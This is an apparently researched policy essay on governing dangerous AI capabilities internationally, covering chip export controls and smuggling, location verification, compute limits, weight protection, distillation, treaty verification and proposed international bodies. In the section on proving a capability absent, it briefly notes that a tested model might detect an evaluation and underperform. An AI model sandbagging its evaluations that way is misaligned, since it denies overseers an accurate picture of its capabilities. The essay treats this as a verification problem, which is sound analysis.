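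The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but many have arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations, most not yet proven in court, account for nearly 300,000, and the rest depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation based on the number of sellers in China's gray market gave a similar total.

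Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. For example, Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that a computer dealer bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, shipped them to Kuala Lumpur with papers naming a false final customer, and had them sent on to China. Exporters did not need a license for shipments to Malaysia at the time.

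A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Since November 19, American rules have required a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rules also require licenses for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

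The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must now keep records of how a foreign data center checks who owns its customers. A customer could still hide behind a front company or spread its rentals over several data centers. The rules count linked data centers together, but this only works if someone discovers the link.

### Finding out where a chip is

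One proposal for curbing chip smuggling is to verify chips' locations remotely. A server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a code that identifies it. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, for example, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. A slower response proves little, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. The method is good at clearing honest owners, and it gives investigators a list of other owners to visit.

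A smuggler with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the secret code that identifies it and leave another device in Malaysia to respond to location checks in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical quirks instead, but they have tested this only on a small scale. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, finds that signal checks backed by physical inspections are the most workable option, but warns that the shortcomings of these checks have received too little attention.

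The chip industry's trade association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring a bill to require tracking, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not set a deadline or explained how it will verify locations.

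Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law in early December, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits instead of electronic tracking. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, sensibly objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand. Even perfect tracking would not reveal who is using a chip or for what.

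### What a limit on computing misses

Some proposals would limit how much computing a developer may use to train a model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between training computing and performance on standard benchmarks, so computing is a good proxy for a model's general ability. A limit on it therefore suits the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which aims to halt general progress. It is much less useful for selective control, because the amount of computing doesn't indicate whether a model will help attackers more than defenders.

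The problem is clearest with specialized biological models. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of pieces of training data, and then by six. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has about 40 billion weights and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 2% of the 10²⁶ operations above which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general-purpose models.

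The November rules on rented chips have the same gap. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s could train a model like Evo 2 about four times a year. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to train such a model without reaching the threshold.

The 2023 order tried to deal with this by setting a limit a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would have covered Evo 2. But to apply this limit, an inspector has to know what data a model is being trained on, and counting chips doesn't reveal that. Further training can also use too little computation to reach even a low limit, as when Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses for about $80. Any fixed limit also becomes less effective over time, because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling.

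### Protecting the weights

To prevent theft, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting access to a model's weights to as few employees as possible and vetting those employees. Firewalls are not enough, because an employee may leak a model out of conviction, or a foreign government may pressure a researcher who is visiting family. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to share what they know about hackers' methods with AI companies.

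They aim to keep out terrorists and disloyal insiders, and think that keeping out a superpower is implausible. Keeping out a superpower could take years and would mean removing many of the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. In 2025, Chinese nationals made up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies. Focusing on terrorists and insiders is reasonable if the main danger is terrorism. But if a government steals a copy, terrorists have a second place to steal it from, and that government may guard it badly or publish it.

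Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about model weights being published than about a rival power stealing them, because nobody can take weights back once they are public. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

Such a ban would need to define "expert". OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on written questions about laboratory work in 2025, but beginners who used models from that year gained no clear benefit in an actual laboratory. The ban might already cover several models or none, depending on which test it used.

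No such ban exists. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that in November the United States even removed an export control written specifically for model weights. This had little practical effect because the government had never enforced the control and it did not cover published weights.

### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, gives a competitor some of a model's skill without its weights. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent under $500 to collect 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and under $100 to train a small Meta model on them. In their informal comparison, the copy did about as well as the original. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such copies picked up the original's style much better than its knowledge. But in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of several small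 models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own large model. Distillation can therefore transfer more than style if the examples are good and the smaller model is already competent.

A company can look for customers who send huge numbers of systematic questions, but someone trying to copy its model can spread the questions over many accounts, and each question may look like ordinary programming work. The company could also show less of the model's reasoning or limit how much anyone can use it, but both would inconvenience honest customers.

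Filters on dangerous requests give partial protection against copying, because a copy can't learn from answers that the original never gives. A competitor that copies Fable 5.1 gets few examples of working cyberattacks, but it can still collect examples of programming and reasoning, the skills from which Mythos Preview's hacking ability emerged. Copying can therefore undermine a restriction even if every filter works. The copier also needs chips and a good model to start from, so controls on chips make copying somewhat harder.

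### Screening users and sharing warnings

Under tiered access, a company can check who is using its model and ban people who misuse it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the checks that biologists go through to obtain dangerous materials. But someone banned by one company can go to another unless the companies warn each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes could help companies share information about threats, modeled on an American cybersecurity program in the energy industry. They are mainly concerned with attacks on AI developers, but the same institutes could pass on warnings about users.

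Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. Most people that filters flag are innocent, so if companies shared a list of everyone flagged, one company's false alarm could shut a biologist out of every leading model. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a person has reviewed and by letting users appeal. Sharing across borders is harder because a list of suspects can reveal what a government's intelligence agencies know. The US government would hesitate to send such a list to China, and a Chinese company would have little reason to trust it.

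Hendrycks and colleagues would also hold developers partly liable if someone uses their models to cause great harm. They prefer this to licensing because good safeguards may change every year, faster than regulators can learn about them. Liability works only if a court can enforce its judgment against the company.

None of these measures stops someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. If they rent a machine instead, the cloud company could still check their identity, but the November rules focus on Chinese and certain other foreign ownership and on customers that use hundreds of chips, while many open-weight models run on far fewer.

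### Declaring large training runs

An agreement between the United States and China would probably start with something easier to observe than individual users, such as large training runs. *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, considers an agreement in which each country declares in advance any training run above an agreed size. The declarations are meant to warn the other side, and neither country has to stop training.

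Laboratories and data centers would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint secretariat would check these records against lists of each country's chips and other evidence, such as power use, and could ask to visit a site if it found a mismatch. The countries would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Splitting a training run among several companies or countries would make it harder to notice, so other states that host chips would have to cooperate. Monitoring could use some existing tools, including satellite images and computer logs, but the treaty and the secretariat are only proposals. The arrangement also depends on both countries expecting the race to stay close, because a leader that hopes for a lasting monopoly has little reason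 to warn its rival.

### Chips that report on their own use

Nvidia's newest chips can already prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. Aarne and Petrie propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would use an extra processor to do much more, such as proving that a chip took part only in declared training runs. Some components exist, but nobody has built a device that rival governments both trust.

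One way to cheat would be to build a hidden flaw into devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest international supervision of production, with perhaps one in a thousand finished devices taken apart and tested. If n devices contain the flaw, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table assumes that the test always finds the flaw.

| Devices with a hidden flaw | What a cheat might do with them | Chance that testing catches one |
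|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract a powerful model | 0.1% |
| 100 | Run a model in forbidden ways, or adapt it | about 10% |
| 1,000 | Do the same on a larger scale | about 63% |
| 10,000 | Train a large model in secret | over 99.9% |

Random testing would therefore work well against a secret training program but would do little to prevent the theft of a model, which may take only one faulty device. Aarne and Petrie propose other protections, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that nobody can arrange to buy the faulty ones.

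The system would also have to account for the powerful chips that companies already own, which lack the extra processor. Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious groups could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing. They think this matters little for governing the most powerful models, but it could matter a great deal for a small biological model.

### Why monitoring exposes secrets

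In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each visit would have reassured the visiting side but also given it a chance to spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

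*Proving the Negative* uses this episode to argue that better monitoring of AI can make an agreement harder to reach, because it reveals more secrets. To confirm the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. A rival could learn from the answers how quickly the monitored country can assemble computing power for a crisis and how its best laboratory works.

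Even summarized data, such as a series of monthly totals, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines it with satellite images and job advertisements. AI that is better at detecting hidden training runs will probably also be better at drawing such inferences, and a rival can keep today's records for a future system to analyze. If a government responds by disclosing less, there is more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more inspections.

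The essay proposes "filterability", which means the inspected country should be able to check exactly what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, so that it doesn't have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. The essay acknowledges that it is conjecture whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a hostile government.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one possible design. Data centers would install hardware used only for verification, and a separate data center that both sides had checked would analyze the results without exposing the underlying data. According to the report, verifying AI in mobile devices such as weapons would be much more difficult politically.

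Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector, which would examine a laboratory's code and commands on site and might report only whether the laboratory was complying. The AI could be deleted after the visit, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. But the inspected country would need proof that the AI had no hidden way to send out secrets, and the other country would need proof that nobody had tampered with it. The two countries would still need a way to establish trust, but only in one program rather than a whole data center.

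### Proving that a capability is absent

Suppose two countries each promise to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and not to possess an AI system that can take over a well-defended company network.

An inspector at a site with 1,000 H100s can use arithmetic to check the first promise there. At the precision commonly used for training, each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running nonstop for a year, the site could perform at most about 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the limit. Training at lower precision could double that total, which would still be under the limit. The inspector can do this check without seeing any code, but it doesn't cover other sites the country might have.

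To check the second promise, the inspector could test the country's best model on a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy. If the model takes over the network, the country has broken its promise. A failure is much less informative, because the country may have handed over a weaker model, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed. The model might also have succeeded with a skilled operator and better tools, or after a little more training. Unlike a chip count, which puts an upper limit on the size of a training run, a test shows only the minimum that a model can do.

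Technical checks could help confirm that the model under test is the one the country actually uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) expects basic versions of these checks soon but warns that current chips may not be secure enough to stop a well-funded government from cheating. It adds that evaluators are still falling behind what AI can do.

Evaluations are still worth including because, unlike computing limits, they can directly measure whether a model helps attackers. An agreement could require tests for every model above a certain size, and for models of any size trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Since testers will miss some of what a model can do, it would be prudent to restrict models that come close to the danger level.

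States could also agree to verify a procedure instead of the absence of a capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of checking that companies deploy powerful models widely only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security. An inspector would have to confirm that the agreed tests took place and that the company deployed the model that was tested. This is easier than proving that a model can't do something, but it would not cover a model that a government keeps for its own use.

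## What kind of international body could both restrict and share?

Even if inspectors can check an agreement on AI, somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, who may use them and when the limits should end. The Institute for Law and AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies. Designs for selective control differ mainly in who would hold the dangerous capability. The holders might be the few countries that already have it, a group of allies, or an international body that takes it over. States might also agree that nobody should develop it.

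### Separate bodies for rules and access

Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set safety standards for the most powerful models. It would help governments adopt the standards and might check whether they had done so. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and monitors whether governments adopt them, and governments can ban flights from countries that fall short. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could likewise refuse to import AI from countries the new organization has not certified.

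A company with foreign customers would then want its own government to earn the certificate. The threat is much weaker against a company that publishes its model's weights, because people can download them without an importer. It has no effect on a military laboratory that sells nothing.

Ho and colleagues propose sharing beneficial AI through a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies. It could buy access to existing models or pay developers to build what poorer countries need. One precedent is Gavi, an organization that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative could also use AI to protect its members, for example by repairing the software that runs their power grids, or by showing their experts what threats other AI systems will soon pose.

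Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could do all this safely. It would have to give many people access in order to spread the benefits, and give many governments a share of control in order to be legitimate. Both make it more likely that a dangerous model gets out. They suggest restricting the movement of model weights and excluding states likely to use AI for war, or admitting only states that accept the safety rules. Even so, they leave open whether the Collaborative could hold technology powerful enough to make the world more stable without also spreading it.

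This doubt is most serious if the Collaborative owns a frontier model. If it only bought access and passed on patches and scans, it would have no weights to lose. But it would depend on its suppliers and their governments, which could cut it off, as the United States cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026. Contracts with both American and Chinese companies would reduce that risk, if both governments allowed them.

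Keeping the two bodies separate would avoid a weakness of the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear energy and polices it. The two would still have to coordinate, because a country would lose little by breaking the safety rules if the Collaborative kept serving it.

### A few countries keep the capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three arrangements that states could negotiate. The one they consider most feasible, which they call NPT+, is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, the countries that already have a technology keep it, agree on norms for using it, and stop others from getting it. In return, they share its economic benefits. With AI, they could do this partly by letting other countries use models through an API.

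NPT+ requires the least from the most powerful states, whose consent matters most. It also needs less intrusive inspections than the alternatives, because officials can track goods that cross borders without watching everything that happens inside a country. Cheating is also less tempting when its effect on the balance of power is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes that balance far less than the first.

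They also expect such an arrangement to erode. Excluded countries want the technology, companies want to sell it to them, and the pressure grows as the danger seems to recede. During the Cold War, Western countries strictly controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, but afterward they replaced those controls with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Leading states also tend to overlook violations by their friends. Even if such an arrangement held, it would permanently divide countries into those with the technology and those without it.

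NPT+ does little to stop the leading states from racing each other, so Emery-Xu and colleagues think it works best if the risks level off as the technology matures. NPT+ seems better suited to keeping a capability from terrorists, because with fewer holders there are fewer places to steal it from. But AI companies in the leading states can undo the arrangement by publishing weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The norms would therefore have to cover what companies may release as well as how governments use AI.

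### Nobody develops it

Under verified limits, all countries accept the same restrictions on developing AI. In the milder version, each government enforces them at home and an outside body at most reports on compliance. In the stronger version, an international body could block large training runs.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a clear advantage in limits on development, which can prevent accidents that NPT+ would allow among the leading states. But they find no clear example of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The great powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones, which were more useful to them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses that would not have worked well, and the United States withdrew once the technology looked more promising.

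The words "for which they had no substitute" exclude some important successes. In 1987, the same two countries agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles and let inspectors check, but both kept other missiles that could hit many of the same targets. Governments would more easily accept a limit on AI if the systems it allowed could do most of what they wanted.

Before accepting a limit, a government would want to know how long it would take to detect a violation, how long the violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, and whether it could stop the violator in that time. It would also want to know whether it would be worse off than before if the agreement collapsed. A limit could make a collapse more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that it might hold several countries just short of a breakthrough, all close enough to race for it.

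Verified limits are also a poor fit for selective control, because it is much easier for inspectors to count chips than to prove that a dangerous capability is absent.

### One international body holds it

The most ambitious option is an international monopoly, in which one body would control something essential to building advanced AI, most likely the supply of advanced chips. Countries could still write code and analyze data, but couldn't build the most powerful models without the body's participation. In 1946, American officials proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have controlled uranium in much the same way.

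Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this would take less surveillance than verified limits. If no country has enough chips for a dangerous training run, inspectors don't have to work out what each run is for. The body's lead might also be so large that nobody would bother to compete with it.

Someone could capture the body and use its technology to dominate everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect developing countries to hesitate before trusting richer ones with so much power. They consider requiring cryptographic keys from several major powers for each training run, so that any of them could block it. The body might also put its data centers where any major power could destroy them. Doing so would reassure the United States and China but not Kenya, which lacks the weapons to destroy them and would lose access to the technology if someone else did.

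A monopoly on the strongest models also leaves weaker but dangerous ones uncontrolled. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that global inspections would also be necessary if even modest AI can help make biological weapons. This is a serious limitation, because specialized biological models take far less computing power to train than the largest language models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if states agree on none of these arrangements, one country might pull so far ahead that it can set the rules alone. They also think it is too early to say which arrangement would work best.

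### A club of allied suppliers

A smaller group of countries could start sooner. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a version of Atoms for Peace led by the United States and its democratic allies, which control much of the advanced chip supply. They would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the rules.

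*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) adds an international agency that would certify countries' AI regulations. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, and the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Certification would be a more objective test for admission to the club than good relations with the United States, provided the agency can refuse to certify an American ally or the United States itself.

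Clubs can decide faster because they have fewer members and more shared interests. Some also grow. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with the G7 and now has about 40 members, and many other countries follow its standards. But Ho and colleagues note that a club may find it harder to recruit countries later, since the newcomers had no part in writing its rules.

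The Toda Peace Institute, which studies conflict prevention, argues that a coalition of democracies would lack both legitimacy and a way to verify compliance. Inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, not only the countries they already trust. The strongest open-weight models come largely from Chinese companies, so a coalition that excludes China can restrict those companies' access to chips but not what they publish.

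The United States has already tried to sort countries for this purpose. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a rule that let its closest allies buy advanced AI chips fairly freely but capped sales to most other countries. According to the Hudson Institute, critics called the system unrealistic and unenforceable. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania were outside the top tier even though they belong to NATO. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect.

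Some analysts wanted to improve the tiers instead of abandoning them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended better treatment for India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage in deals with countries that had not chosen between the United States and China. CNAS (2025) recommended offering partners useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. This would share the benefits without spreading the means to build dangerous models, but it would not satisfy countries that want independence more than applications such as better hospital care.

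In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that even cautious sharing under a common institution is a trap. They expect China to cheat on any agreement, and they want the United States and its allies to deny it chips, software, cloud computing and skilled people. They warn that Atoms for Peace helped weapons programs. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) The nuclear record supports caution about what to share. But denial alone gives other countries no reason to help stop smugglers, and it can't remove Chinese models that are already public.

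### Testing and classifying a capability

The body needs a procedure for deciding individual cases, whichever countries belong to it. Suppose a company's new model can find unknown flaws in industrial controllers and write programs that exploit them. These controllers are the small computers that start pumps and open valves in water plants. Suppose also the United States, China and most other countries have joined an agency with a technical staff and a council of governments. The rules and numbers that follow are invented.

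The AI institute in the developer's country tests the model, and an institute from another country repeats the most important tests because the developer's government might hide a capability that its own spies want to use. The visiting testers could learn how to attack real plants, so they use a simulated plant with software written for the test. Both institutes might still underestimate the model's capabilities, and the procedure doesn't start unless the developer reports the model.

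A technical panel then classifies the capability separately for each field of use. The panel judges it defense-dominant for cloud software, because the companies can patch their own servers within days, but offense-dominant for industrial controllers, because many utilities run the same equipment for decades and rarely update it. The model is the same in both fields, so the classification can only guide who gets access and for what purpose.

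The panel will sometimes be wrong. It has reason to be cautious, because nobody can recall published weights, but it will rarely be sure, so restricting every model it is unsure about would hold back many useful ones. Its members may also be tempted to call a foreign competitor's product dangerous. The agency could publish the panel's reasons, without details that would help attackers, and bar members from voting on models made by their own countries' companies or those companies' direct competitors.

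Ho and colleagues identify slow standard-setting as a major weakness of international bodies, and a slow decision here would leave more controllers vulnerable. Suppose that once the controllers' makers have the model, they and the utilities repair or disconnect 15% of the remaining vulnerable controllers each month. If the makers get the model immediately, about 38% (0.85⁶) of the controllers are still vulnerable after six months. If the agency takes three months to decide, about 61% (0.85³) are still vulnerable at that point, because defenders have had only three months to work.

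The agency's staff could avoid most of this delay by giving the makers provisional access within days and letting the council confirm or reverse the decision later. A dishonest recipient would keep whatever it had learned before a reversal, so provisional access should go only to organizations that have already passed a security check.

### Who gets the model

The council might decide on access as follows:

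| Recipient | What it gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller makers and selected national computer emergency teams | The full model, running on the developer's servers | An employee misuses it, or a government team passes what it learns to military hackers. |
| Utilities and security firms with permission to test a plant | A version that finds flaws and suggests repairs but won't write exploits | A skilled attacker gets access and writes the exploit without the model. |
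| Utilities without security staff | Tested patches, warnings and help from a regional team | Attackers study the patch and strike before the utility installs it. |

Nobody outside the developer gets the weights, so someone who captured the agency would not get the model. However, the agency has to rely on the developer's government to enforce its decisions.

The council's voting rules matter as much as the categories. If the United States and China can each veto a decision, either can deny a rival's water plants the best protection. If neither has a veto, they may ignore the votes they lose. The fund that helps developing countries stop using ozone-depleting chemicals uses a compromise. When its members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

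A similar rule for AI would keep the leading states from deciding alone and poorer states from overruling them. But the two groups could easily deadlock. The staff's provisional decision would then stay in force, which would give a few officials more power than the governments intended.

### Conditions and appeals

The council sets the conditions, the developer monitors use, and national regulators punish violations. A recipient may test only equipment it owns or has permission to examine, and it must report each flaw to the equipment's maker within a week. It may not use the model for attacks, though a government can easily break this condition in secret.

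If the developer suspects an attack, it can suspend a user immediately, but the agency must review the suspension within three days. Without that review, the developer's government could have users suspended over an ordinary political quarrel by calling it a security problem. Even with the review, an emergency team that loses access during an attack needs someone else to scan its systems within hours.

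Suppose Zambia's emergency team applies for the full model and the council refuses because the team has no secure office. The team appeals to three independent experts, one chosen by Zambia, one by the agency and the third by the other two. Besides upholding or reversing the refusal, the experts should be able to order other remedies, such as having the agency provide a secure room at a regional center until Zambia has its own.

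Appeals are harder when the council acts on secret intelligence. The United States might say that a foreign security firm works for criminals but refuse to reveal how it knows. The experts could examine the evidence without showing it to the firm, but then the firm would have little chance of correcting a mistake. If the United States won't show the evidence even to the experts, they should probably give the accusation little weight.

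A fair procedure doesn't help a utility that can't afford to fix the flaws the model finds. The agency would therefore need money for engineers and replacement controllers, or most of the benefit would go to countries that already have both.

### When to relax the controls

The council should set an end date when it imposes the restriction, because companies and governments with privileged access have a reason to prolong it. For example, the restriction could lapse after 12 months unless both groups of countries vote to renew it. Every three months, the technical panel would measure what share of the original controllers are still vulnerable, and the council could end the restriction early once that share falls below 5%. The measurement may be unreliable, since many utilities don't have a complete list of their equipment.

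At a repair rate of 15% a month, it takes 19 months for the share of controllers still vulnerable to fall below 5%. Open-weight models recently trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months. If a comparable model becomes public after that long, between about a third and a half of the controllers will still be vulnerable. Limiting defenders' access would then serve little purpose, because attackers could download something similar, so the restriction would have to end before the defenses were ready.

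Doubling the repair rate to 30% a month would cut the time to nine months. That is still slightly too slow, but it comes much closer than a few extra votes to renew the restriction would. The agency might do more good by paying for repairs than by policing access. For a biological capability, the date could be years away, and the council would have to renew the restriction many times.

### What exists now

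The bodies that existed at the end of 2026 perform parts of this procedure. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess evidence about AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss how to govern it. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can restrict a model. The panel resembles Ho and colleagues' proposed Commission on Frontier AI, which would seek scientific agreement on the technology's risks and opportunities. Ho and colleagues warn that governments might try to politicize such a body.

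National AI institutes have done more of the technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes have tested models together, but they can't require a foreign company to submit a model or delay its release.

Brookings, a Washington research institute, sees this decentralization as an advantage and considers a single international authority premature. Different groups can try different approaches, and none has to wait for the slowest government. Leicht is more pessimistic in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, arguing that the AI summits, the G7 and cooperation between institutes have produced few realistic ways to build stronger institutions. Decentralization probably works best for testing, since two institutes can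 disagree about a model and both publish their results. It works less well for controlling access, because one country can decide for all the others by publishing a model's weights.

China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most ambitious new institution. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The list of signatories in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African countries, but not the United States, India or any member of the European Union.

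WAICO responds to a real complaint that some countries are left out of AI cooperation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and said that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). None of the countries known to be in Anthropic's Project Glasswing was in Africa or Latin America, while WAICO has founding members in both.

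So far, China has promised mainly to share. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that President Xi Jinping pledged centers for applying AI and 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, which is only about 1,000 places a year for all of them. The founding agreement also mentions safety, but the announced programs don't include testing dangerous models or deciding who may use them.

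Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China wants to use WAICO to write the rules itself and speed technology to itself and its allies. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026. Competition between the two groups makes restrictions harder to enforce, because a country refused by one can turn to the other.

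The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while Beijing calls them an AI dialogue. More importantly, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not give a starting date for the channel, define an incident or specify what information the two sides would exchange.

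Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the US and China were establishing a channel for dialogue on AI. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging these methods could eventually support a common classification of dangerous capabilities.

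Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that before the channel can work, each government would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests warning about incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

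Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation, and President Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead with China. The dialogue might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it is not a bargain in which one country gives up a capability in return for technology.

| Function | Who does part of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* | Power to act on the findings |
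| Testing models | National AI institutes | A right to test every country's strongest models |
| Classifying capabilities as offense- or defense-dominant | No international body | A common standard |
| Deciding who may use a restricted model | Developers and their governments | A formal say for other countries |
| Guaranteeing access | No international body | A promise that the supplier's government can't withdraw |
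| Hearing appeals across borders | No international body | Independent judges and published rules |
| Reporting serious incidents | The planned US–China channel | An agreed threshold and a way to include other countries |
| Checking limits on AI development | No international body | An agreement to check |
| Ending a restriction | Developers and their governments | An agreed test of whether defenses are ready |

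Governments could fill some of these gaps without a treaty. The national institutes could publish a shared classification and invite Chinese experts to comment on it. The United States could give foreign hospitals and emergency teams written reasons when it helps refuse them a model, and let someone outside the government review the refusal. Guaranteeing access would be much harder, because the United States would have to give up the power it used in June 2026 to cut off foreign users with a single letter.
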